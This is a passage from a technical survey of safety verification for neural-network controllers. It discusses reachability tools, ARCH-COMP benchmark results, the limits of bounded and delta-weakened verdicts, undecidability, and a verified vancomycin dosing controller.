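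dReal remains in use for certificates made of ReLU units. Such a function is linear on each of many regions but has kinks between them, where the gradient does not exist. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, proved that it is enough to check the flow's direction separately in each region that the boundary B = 0 crosses. For nonlinear systems they first search for a violation with an optimiser. If it finds none, dReal checks every region, and a delta-sat answer leaves the result open.

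The whole procedure took 3.9 seconds with two state variables and 32 units. It took five and a half hours with three state variables and two layers of 96 units, and just as long for a six-variable system with a certificate of only 20 units. Ren and colleagues also showed that several trained certificates were invalid, which took 31,113 seconds in one case.

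## Neural control benchmarks since 2019

Alongside the work on certificates, researchers continued to compute the states that a neural control loop can reach within a bounded time, but they changed how they represent the network. Verisig integrates a differential equation for every unit, whereas newer tools replace the network with a polynomial plus an error interval and use both to compute the plant's flowpipe. Since 2019, developers have tried such tools on shared problems in ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" that does not rank its entrants.

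### Replacing the network with a polynomial

In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Verisig's developers Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues attribute the tool's limited scalability to integrating the sigmoids. They instead approximate each sigmoid or tanh by a Taylor polynomial and bound the error using the unit's input range. The network then consists only of resets, with no flows. On four benchmarks, including Mountain Car and the quadrotor, the new method scaled about ten times better with no loss of precision. Verisig 2.0 also uses Taylor models.

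A Taylor polynomial needs derivatives, and a ReLU unit has none at its kink. ReachNN and POLAR use Bernstein polynomials, which need only the function's values at evenly spaced points. For max(0, z) with z between −1 and 1, the values at −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 0 and 1, and the Bernstein polynomial of degree two is (z + 1)²/4. It is never below the true function and at most 0.25 above it, so the polynomial plus an error interval from −0.25 to 0 contains the unit's output everywhere on this range.

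ReachNN fits one polynomial to the whole network. With degree d in each of n inputs, this polynomial has (d + 1)ⁿ coefficients, or 531,441 for degree two and 12 inputs. POLAR avoids this growth by approximating each unit with a polynomial in one variable and combining the results layer by layer. According to the *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022), POLAR also keeps the error terms symbolic through the linear maps between layers, which limits the wrapping effect. POLAR is designed to enclose the function that takes starting states to later states, not just its range.

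### One tanh unit with and without the dependence

The difference between a function and its range matters most when a controller works well. In the earlier example, the plant is dx/dt = u and the one-unit controller is u = −tanh(2x). Here the controller reads x every 0.5 seconds and holds its output in between, so x becomes x + 0.5u after one period. The initial value of x is between −0.2 and 0.2.

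| | Interval for u | Polynomial for u |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the network | −0.38 to 0.38 | −2x + e, with e between −0.0201 and 0.0201 |
| New x | x + 0.5u | x − x + 0.5e = 0.5e |
| Range of the new x | −0.39 to 0.39 | −0.0101 to 0.0101 |

The polynomial gives the true range. The interval version almost doubles the range of x, because it allows x = 0.2 together with u = 0.38, although the controller always pushes x towards zero. After a second period, the interval version would put x between −0.72 and 0.72, while the true states lie within 0.000002 of zero.

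Splitting can tighten the interval version, but a solver would need about 40 pieces to narrow the first range to ±0.02. Four state variables split this finely would make 2.56 million boxes. The error of the polynomial −2x reaches 3 for x between −2 and 2, so the polynomial tools also need small starting sets, higher degrees or some splitting.

In *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) warned that simply combining a tool for differential equations with a tool for networks leads to severe overestimation. Ivanov and colleagues later compared their method with NNV, which analyses the network and the plant in turn and represents sets as "star sets". On a cruise control problem, with both tools tuned to take about the same time, Ivanov and colleagues' Taylor models gave much smaller reachable sets than NNV. They think the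 likely cause is the hand-over between network and plant.

### Results in 2026

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four entrants:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which describe a set by polynomials in shared unknowns between −1 and 1.
- JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes, the linear version of these sets, for the network.
- CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with the Taylor models of Flow*.
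- immrax uses intervals and polytopes, and assumes that the controller acts continuously.

The table gives the results of the first three, which all ran on the same server. A time alone means the tool proved the requirement, and a dash means no result appears. The number of state variables is in brackets.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
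| Cart on a spring, ReLU (4) | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU and tanh (4) | 2.4 s | 5.9 s | 0.1 s |
| Cart on a spring, sigmoid (4) | 4.7 s | 7.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Simple car reaching a target (4) | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum (2) | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller (4) | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller (4) | violated | violated | violated |
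| Airplane (12) | violated | violated | violated |
| Attitude of a rotating body (6) | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor (12) | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided |
| Robot passing an obstacle, standard training (4) | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot passing an obstacle, set-based training (4) | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | undecided | – | undecided |
| CartPole (4) | smaller starting set only, 227 s | undecided | – |

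CROWN-Reach's entry for CartPole is listed as "Balancing", presumably the same task. There are also eight versions of an aircraft collision problem, for a total of 23 tasks. Together the three tools settled 21 of them, all except docking and the full version of CartPole.

The two robot controllers have the same architecture, but the second was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the second about 180 times as fast as the first, so training can speed up verification more here than the choice of tool.

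Results from different years are not always comparable, because the organisers changed some tasks. In 2022, when the single pendulum could start at an angle of up to 1.2 radians, all four entrants found that it violated its requirement. The limit is now 1.175 radians. The organisers also widened the safe range for the "less robust" double pendulum, which failed in 2022 but now passes.

The single pendulum also shows that the encoding of the controller can change the verdict. immrax found a violation, while the other tools proved the requirement. In the immrax violation, the pendulum starts from the highest angle and speed and does not fall below 1 radian within the required 0.5 seconds. Both verdicts can be right, because immrax analysed a controller that reacts continuously, while the others analysed one that holds its output for 0.05 seconds. For attitude control, the immrax table lists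 a violation, but the accompanying text describes a proof. The task description may have caused the confusion, since entrants were asked to show that the safety requirement "does not hold".

All of these networks are small. Sasaki and colleagues note that none has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers.

### A sigmoid quadrotor from 2022 to 2026

The quadrotor benchmark is useful for comparing tools over time because its activation functions are smooth and its published starting set and requirement have stayed the same. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid units and computes a new output every 0.1 seconds. Each of the quadrotor's three position and three velocity variables starts between -0.4 and 0.4. Its altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds, or 50 control periods. The 2025 results come from *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas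 Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025).

| Tool | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR | 647 s | absent | absent |
| CORA | 3,943 s | 30 s | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | absent | 3,485 s | 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach | smaller starting set only | smaller starting set only | smaller starting set only |
| NNV | not proved | undecided | absent |

CORA became about 130 times as fast between 2022 and 2025. Part of the speedup may come from hardware, since developers used their own computers in 2022 and a shared server later. The method also changed. In 2022, CORA approximated the first sigmoid layer with quadratic polynomials and the others with linear ones, while the later version can automatically refine its approximation of individual units.

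CROWN-Reach proved the same requirement by dividing the starting set into 1,024 boxes and checking them in parallel. JuliaReach could handle only starting values within 0.004 of zero, which is a hundredth of the required width in each of six variables and so a trillionth of the required volume.

Progress has since slowed. Sasaki and colleagues found that the tools solved almost the same tasks in 2026 as in 2025. The main change was in JuliaReach, whose developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries and cut its time on the "less robust" double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

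### Docking and CartPole

In the docking task, a spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed below a limit that falls with the distance:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

The controller has two layers of 256 tanh units, and the requirement covers 40 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of proving the requirement to its nonlinearity, since speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares. The narrow margin probably also matters. In the worst corner of the starting set, the spacecraft is 70 metres away along each axis and moves at 0.28 m/s along each. Its speed is then 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an enclosure that is too wide by 0.007 m/s prevents a proof. JuliaReach proved the requirement for starting speeds half as large, where the initial margin is at least 0.2 m/s. Simulations have found no violation.

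CartPole has the opposite difficulty, many very short periods. The controller computes a new output every 0.02 seconds, and the requirement extends to 10 seconds, or 500 periods. From the eighth second on, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. CORA's proof covers 40 per cent of the starting range in each of four variables, or 2.6 per cent of the starting set's volume. The longest iSAT3 run of Scheibler and colleagues also covered 500 periods, but for a simpler property.

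### No delta-reachability tool among the entrants

Neither dReach nor any other SMT-based tool for delta-reachability took part in the eight editions of ARCH-COMP's neural network category. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* lists NNV, Verisig and Sherlock as the first entrants. Later entrants included ReachNN*, a faster version of ReachNN, and OVERT, which uses mixed-integer programming. dReach's absence is not specific to neural networks, since it was also missing from the 2025 category for nonlinear systems without them, where *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) lists Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex, JuliaReach and KeYmaera X.

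Sasaki and colleagues do not discuss the reasons. The nearest thing to an explanation is the poor scaling that the Verisig and OVERT developers reported for dReach and dReal.

The size of the quadrotor task makes this explanation plausible. The most compact encoding would put the network in the reset. Each period would then need start and end values for 12 state variables, three held outputs and a clock, plus a duration. For 50 periods, this gives about 1,650 variables and 9,600 sigmoid terms, compared with 616 variables in the longest heart-cell run.

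Docking would require a very large dReal formula, with 512 tanh units for each of 40 periods, or 20,480 tanh terms. It is more suitable in other respects, because the plant is linear, so its motion has an exact solution, and dReal accepts the nonlinear requirement as it stands.

### Finding violations

A flowpipe can overlap the unsafe set even when the system is safe, because it over-approximates the reachable states. CORA left the "less robust" double pendulum undecided, but the other two tools proved the requirement, so any overlap that CORA found came from over-approximation.

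The entrants therefore look for violations separately. CORA first simulates random runs and, if one breaks the requirement, repeats that run with guaranteed bounds. CROWN-Reach has a component that samples starting states. JuliaReach applies its set-based method to a single starting point, because an ordinary simulation can be wrong.

dReach needs no second procedure, because a failed proof leaves it with a witness. But a violating run with guaranteed bounds is a real trajectory of the original model, so when sampling succeeds, the flowpipe tools give a stronger counterexample than a delta-sat answer does.

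The competition hardly tests whether sampling can find violations that are hard to find. For the airplane and the "more robust" double pendulum, the violation occurs when every uncertain variable starts at its highest value, which is one of the first points anyone would try. A controller that fails only in a tiny region inside the starting set would be a better test, and an SMT solver might have an advantage there because it searches the whole set.

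### Discrete choices

The aircraft collision avoidance task, VerticalCAS, has the largest number of discrete choices. Every second, the system advises a pilot to climb, descend or do neither. It consists of nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and the highest of nine outputs determines the new advisory. The pilot then chooses one of up to three accelerations. Over ten seconds, this allows up to 59,049 sequences of choices, and the aircraft must stay apart in all of them.

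None of the entrants in 2026 checked all the possible accelerations. The organisers let tools follow one fixed rule, always choosing either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest. Even for this, CORA and JuliaReach needed custom programs. CROWN-Reach checks at each step that every state in its set leads to the same advice, so its computation never branches. In 2022, POLAR's developers left the task out because their tool could not express it.

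Under these rules, three of the eight versions are safe and five are not. The five violations are conclusive because each results from choices the pilot is allowed to make. The three safety proofs are weaker than the requirement because they cover only the choices these rules select. Even the "worst" rule may not produce the worst outcome, since a choice that brings the aircraft closer now can trigger stronger advice a second later.

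An SMT formula can express all the choices with "or", and this task has no differential equations to integrate. But dReach lists every path separately, so a user would have to write the formula directly for dReal or another solver.

In 2022, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues planned to add benchmarks whose plants are themselves hybrid automata, which they expected to be very challenging for the tools of the time. The 12 benchmarks of 2026 still include no plant that switches between different sets of differential equations, the kind of system Gao and colleagues built dReach for.

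## What a bounded verdict says about a learned controller

For a neural control loop, a "safe" verdict from dReach would prove that no trajectory that begins in the starting set and stays inside the declared ranges enters the unsafe set within k jumps and M time units per mode. The proof would apply to the given plant model, with the given network computed in exact arithmetic. Since each reading is a jump, k determines how much time the verdict covers. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, k = 49 covers 5 seconds, and raising M does not extend this.

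### How each condition can fail

The proof covers only the starting states that were checked. Verisig's proofs for Mountain Car covered 95 per cent of the starting positions, and the controller failed at the edge of the remaining 5 per cent.

The plant model may be wrong. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) verifies controllers for cars and drones after replacing the vehicles' equations of motion with ReLU networks, so its proofs apply to the replacements. A drone that drifts one centimetre further per step than its model predicts can be 15 centimetres off after 15 steps. A dReach user can allow for some of this error by giving uncertain constants a range, as in the heart-cell queries.

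Sensors can fail in ways that the model leaves out. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained tanh networks to steer a small racing car around a corner using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. They used Verisig to check that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, then drove it in a real hallway of the same dimensions. The model assumes that every beam returns the true distance, but a beam that hits a reflective surface can make the wall seem to be missing. The table totals their results for the twelve controllers that used 21 beams, each run ten times.

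| Controllers | Runs without a crash, most reflective surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One verified controller crashed in all ten runs in the unchanged hallway. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the surfaces are covered, but the controllers they could not verify did equally well under the same condition. A follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), adds a noise model learned from real scans to the verified system. The noise model roughly reproduced the real scores of three controllers, but it gave a score of about 30 to a fourth whose real score was 0.

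The computer that runs the network rounds numbers. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) gives the example of a robot at distance p from a wall. Every T seconds, the robot chooses a speed v towards the wall, with v ≥ 0 and Tv ≤ p. In exact arithmetic, it never collides with the wall. But once it touches the wall, the only permitted speed is zero, so any rounding error that makes v positive causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because repeated errors can still push the robot forward and it cannot back away. The paper's solution lets the robot reverse and requires each choice to be safe for every error up to a stated size. A separate tool then generates code for the network that keeps the rounding error below that size.

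A "safe" answer applies only to the original formula, so delta does not cover such errors. The user can add them to the model. For the controller u = −tanh(2x), the reset could allow any u within 0.001 of −tanh(2x), and a "safe" answer would then cover every error up to that size at every reading. A sensor with a known maximum error can be modeled the same way.

The formula may also exclude a trajectory, as it excluded the ball's bounces when the declared speed range was too narrow. An unsat answer looks the same in both cases, so a user should first check that the loop can complete its last control period.

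Finally, the failure may occur after the time horizon ends. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, analysed networks that issue advisories to help pilots avoid other aircraft. In one case, the network issues an advisory to climb, then reverses it, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. A check covering only the first five seconds after the reversal would have missed this.

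### How delta grows along a trajectory

A "delta-unsafe" verdict has the opposite weakness, because the weakened system may behave in ways that the original cannot. Each flow may end as far as delta from the true solution, and the next flow starts from that shifted state. The error grows if the dynamics drive neighbouring states apart, and each later step can add a new error of up to delta.

Suppose the distance between neighbouring states changes by a factor g in each step. After n steps, the errors at the ends of the flows can add up to

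δ(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹) = δ(gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

With delta at 0.001, this gives:

| Factor per step | After 11 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.0046 | 0.0050 |
| 1.1 | 0.019 | 1.2 |
| e (2.718) | 35 | 3 × 10¹⁸ |

A flow dx/dt = x that lasts one time unit multiplies any earlier error by e, and a run of depth 10 has eleven such flows. With a delta of 0.001, the errors from the flows can add up to about 35. The starting condition and the resets are also loosened by delta, which raises the total to about 130. In practice the declared ranges cap the error, so the weakened trajectory could end almost anywhere in the box. To keep the total error from the flows below 0.01, the user would need a delta of about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

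These are worst cases, and a good controller limits the slack by pulling nearby states together. Near zero, the small tanh loop shrinks distances between states by about 20 per cent per period, so its total slack stays near 0.01 for any number of periods, even with the resets included. But a controller may pull states together in normal operation and let them separate near the states where it fails, which is where a search for unsafe trajectories leads. A network that chooses between discrete actions can also turn a tiny error into a different action. Over the 50 periods of the quadrotor benchmark or the 500 of CartPole, a user cannot tell from the verdict alone whether the witness reveals a fault in the controller or results from accumulated slack.

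Simulation can often show whether a delta-sat answer is a false alarm. The user takes the starting values from the witness, moves them back into the original starting set if the weakening allowed them outside it, and simulates the original loop from there. For example, suppose the small tanh loop starts between 0.8 and 1, and the unsafe set is x ≥ 0.905 after one period. With delta at 0.001, dReach may return a witness that starts at 1.001 and ends above 0.904, which satisfies the weakened goal. A simulation from 1 ends at 0.9036, outside the unsafe set. With delta at 0.0001, unsat is the only correct answer, so the alarm at 0.001 was false.

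If the simulated run enters the unsafe set, the user has found a real failure of the model, unless simulator error explains the result. Validated enclosures can bound that error. If the run does not enter the unsafe set, the witness may still lie close to a real failure. Comparing the simulated trajectory with the witness step by step shows where they separate, and the user can try other starting points nearby before running dReach again with a smaller delta.

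### Whether a finite horizon is enough

Teuber and colleagues object to time-bounded tools in general because their guarantees cover only a period measured in seconds, whereas a car's cruise control must be safe however long the trip is.

A bounded verdict can be enough for the many missions that last a limited time. Wu and colleagues give the example of a drone that needs 50 steps to pass a group of obstacles, and they call finite-step reachability more pragmatic than a proof for all time. They train controllers for a short horizon first and then lengthen it. They save states that come close to violating safety and reuse them in later training. If one controller cannot cover the whole starting set, they train others for the remaining parts.

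| Task | Steps verified | Most steps verified for any other method |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in two dimensions, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in two dimensions, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 15 | 4 |

The full episodes last 500 steps, so the proofs cover between 3 and 16 per cent of them. For the rest, Wu and colleagues rely on ten million sampled starting points, none of which led to a violation. This makes a frequent failure very unlikely, but proofs were supposed to replace this kind of evidence. They acknowledge that their guarantees are clearly weaker than proofs for all time. The reply works when the proof covers the whole mission, as it would for a drone that finishes after 50 steps, but it doesn't answer the objection about cruise control.

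### Trajectories that return to the starting set

A bounded proof can also establish safety for all time. If every trajectory that starts in a set S stays safe for one control period and is back in S at the next reading, the same proof applies to every later period. This argument requires that the equations not change with time and that S restrict every variable that carries over from one period to the next. S need not restrict the held output, because the controller recomputes it at each reading.

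The tanh loop with its original starting range, 0.8 to 1, does not meet this condition. After one period x lies between 0.708 and 0.904, which is partly outside the range. The larger set [−1, 1] works. One period takes x to x − 0.1·tanh(2x), which increases with x, so the two ends of the interval give the extremes:

[−1, 1] → [−0.904, 0.904]

Between readings, x changes linearly, so it never leaves [−1, 1]. If the unsafe states are those with |x| ≥ 1.2, the loop stays safe forever, including from every start between 0.8 and 1.

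dReach could prove this with a query for a single period that starts anywhere in [−1, 1] and has |x| > 1 at the end as its goal. To end above 1, x would have to start above 0.903, but from there the controller lowers it by at least 0.094 during the period. No start satisfies both conditions, and the same argument excludes an end below −1. The margin of 0.096 also rules out a false alarm at a delta of 0.001.

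A suitable set is harder to find when the system has several variables. For a moving cart, a box rarely works, because a cart that is at the edge and moving outwards will leave the box before the controller can turn it around. The set has to exclude such combinations of position and velocity, as the region inside a barrier certificate does. It may also help to let trajectories return after several periods instead of one, provided that the proof also covers the time in between.

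A tool that computes reachable sets can automatically look for a set that the system never leaves once it is inside. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, compute the reachable states at each control step and stop when the set for one step lies inside the set for the previous step. The states then stay in that set. If no trajectory has been unsafe by then, the controller is safe for all time.

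Their controllers divide the state space into small cells and choose one action per cell. If a check fails, their method searches backwards for cells where a different action would have kept the system safe, and changes the action only in those cells. On a cruise-control task, the starting set covered about 96 per cent of the states from which a car closing in on another could still avoid a crash. The method repaired all five trained controllers, and every run reached a repeating set within 200 steps, so the objection about trip length does not apply to this model. On a docking task, the proofs cover the whole mission, up to the point where the spacecraft has docked.

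A controller that fails the check may still be safe. For a car in two dimensions, Kresse and colleagues saw no violation in 1,000 simulated runs, but the check reported a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough to obtain a proof. They could not tell whether those cells had contained rare real failures or the computed sets had been too wide.

### Why no algorithm settles every neural loop

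No algorithm can decide, for every neural-network control system, whether it stays safe for all time. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this, again using a two-counter machine, but with the controller performing the machine's computation for an almost trivial plant.

The state consists of three numbers: the current line of the program and the values of the two counters. At each reading, a ReLU network computes the line and counter values that follow, and the plant adopts its output as the new state. The network has a group of units for each instruction and must activate the right group. ReLU units can test whether the current line is number ℓ. With z as the difference between the two line numbers, the expression

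max(0, z + 1) − 2·max(0, z) + max(0, z − 1)

equals 1 if z is 0, and 0 if z is any other whole number. The loop reaches the program's last line exactly if the machine halts, so reachability for such loops is undecidable.

A network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers is enough to make reachability undecidable. One hidden layer also suffices if the number of inputs may grow with the program being simulated. The counters in this construction can grow without limit, which dReach's declared ranges would prevent. But bounding the state would not make the problem decidable, because an older proof by Siegelmann and Sontag, which Schilling and Zimmermann also cite, shows undecidability for networks whose units stay between 0 and 1. dReach avoids the undecidability by limiting the number of jumps.

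For simple plants, such as those that apply one of several linear maps at each step, an algorithm can compute the states after one step, two steps and so on. It eventually finds a target state if one is reachable and otherwise runs forever, so it can confirm that a loop is unsafe but not that it is safe. Any method for proving safety for all time must therefore fail on some safe loops, however long it runs.

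### Proving the control rule before the network

Teuber and colleagues avoid a general search by starting from a proof that people have already constructed. They use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for stating and proving properties of programs that contain differential equations. Their method has three parts:

1. A person writes a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, and proves that any controller that follows it is safe forever. The proof supplies an invariant, which here means a set of states that the system never leaves.
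2. The method turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to its permitted actions.
3. A solver searches for a state in the invariant where the network chooses a forbidden action. If the answer is unsat, the network inherits the proof.

For the robot at the wall, the invariant is p ≥ 0 and the envelope contains the speeds from 0 to p/T. If T is 0.5 seconds and the controller is v = tanh(p), the query is whether any p ≥ 0 satisfies tanh(p) < 0 or tanh(p) > 2p. None does, because 0 ≤ tanh(p) ≤ p ≤ 2p for all p ≥ 0, so the robot is safe for all time. As with a barrier certificate, the query needs only one copy of the network.

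dReal accepts such a query for a tanh network, but it might not prove this one, because at p = 0 both sides of tanh(p) > 2p are zero, which leaves no margin for delta. The missing margin is also what made the robot vulnerable to rounding. It affected one of the case studies from 2024 too, a cruise-control envelope with continuously adjustable acceleration. Teuber and colleagues found in 2025 that small errors in the controller's output could make it unsafe, and they had to modify it.

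The solver of Teuber and colleagues handles only ReLU networks, the largest with 270 units, although their theory also covers sigmoids. Reachability for neural loops is undecidable, but the query for ReLU networks is decidable because the user supplies the envelope and the invariant. They applied the method to eight aircraft collision networks, with the other aircraft in level flight. Two networks were safe, and proving this took less than half an hour each. The other six were unsafe, and listing all their dangerous regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours each. When the other aircraft could climb or descend, even the two safe networks had counterexamples.

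*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the same logic to a network with three outputs. The car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates depending on which output is largest. The proof shows that this controller allows only actions that an already verified controller also allows.

### A controller for vancomycin doses

Vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, damages the kidneys if the dose is too high and may leave the infection untreated if it is too low. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) proves that a neural network that chooses a dose every 12 hours never raises the drug's concentration in the blood above a limit, however long the treatment lasts.

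Their model treats the body as a single volume V that absorbs the drug at rate a and eliminates it at rate b. A dose D adds this concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D·a/(V(a − b)) · (e^(−bt) − e^(−at))

The concentration from one dose peaks at t = ln(a/b)/(a − b), then falls. The safety condition is that the current concentration c plus the peak of the new dose does not exceed the limit.

Suppose a is 1 per hour, b is 0.1 per hour, V is 50 litres and the limit is 20 mg per litre. The peak comes after 2.6 hours and is 0.774·D/V. If the current concentration is 12 mg per litre, the new dose may add at most 8 mg per litre, so it must not exceed about 517 mg.

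The proof for all time is by induction over doses. If the concentration is within the limit at one reading, it stays within the limit until the next. All earlier doses have passed their peaks by the first of these readings, because the interval between doses is longer than the time to the peak, so their combined contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most its peak, which the condition already allows for. For a 24-day treatment, the length of the simulations, a bounded formula would need 48 copies of the network, while this argument needs one.

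Sirman and colleagues split the verification between two programs. The peak is proportional to the dose, so the condition is linear in the network's input and output, and Marabou, a solver for ReLU networks, can check it. The proof assistant Rocq checks the induction and the exponentials. The Vehicle language translates a single specification for both programs. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and also receives the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

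When the concentration is at the limit, the only safe dose is zero, but the trained network always outputs a slightly positive number. Sirman and colleagues therefore require the output to be tiny whenever the concentration is within 1 per cent of the limit, and treat doses that small as zero.

The theorem as printed adds up the concentrations from the controller's own doses but leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, even though the network's first dose depends on this amount. The gap looks repairable, because the induction still works with the initial amount included if that amount is already falling.

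Even without a time limit, the proof still depends on the other conditions. Rocq takes Marabou's result as an unchecked axiom, so an error in the solver could invalidate the proof. The model assumes that patients swallow the drug, but doctors give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs little of it. The model also keeps each patient's elimination rate constant, although the kidneys clear the drug and may deteriorate during treatment. The theorem does not address whether the treatment works. A controller that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy the safety condition, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats infections.
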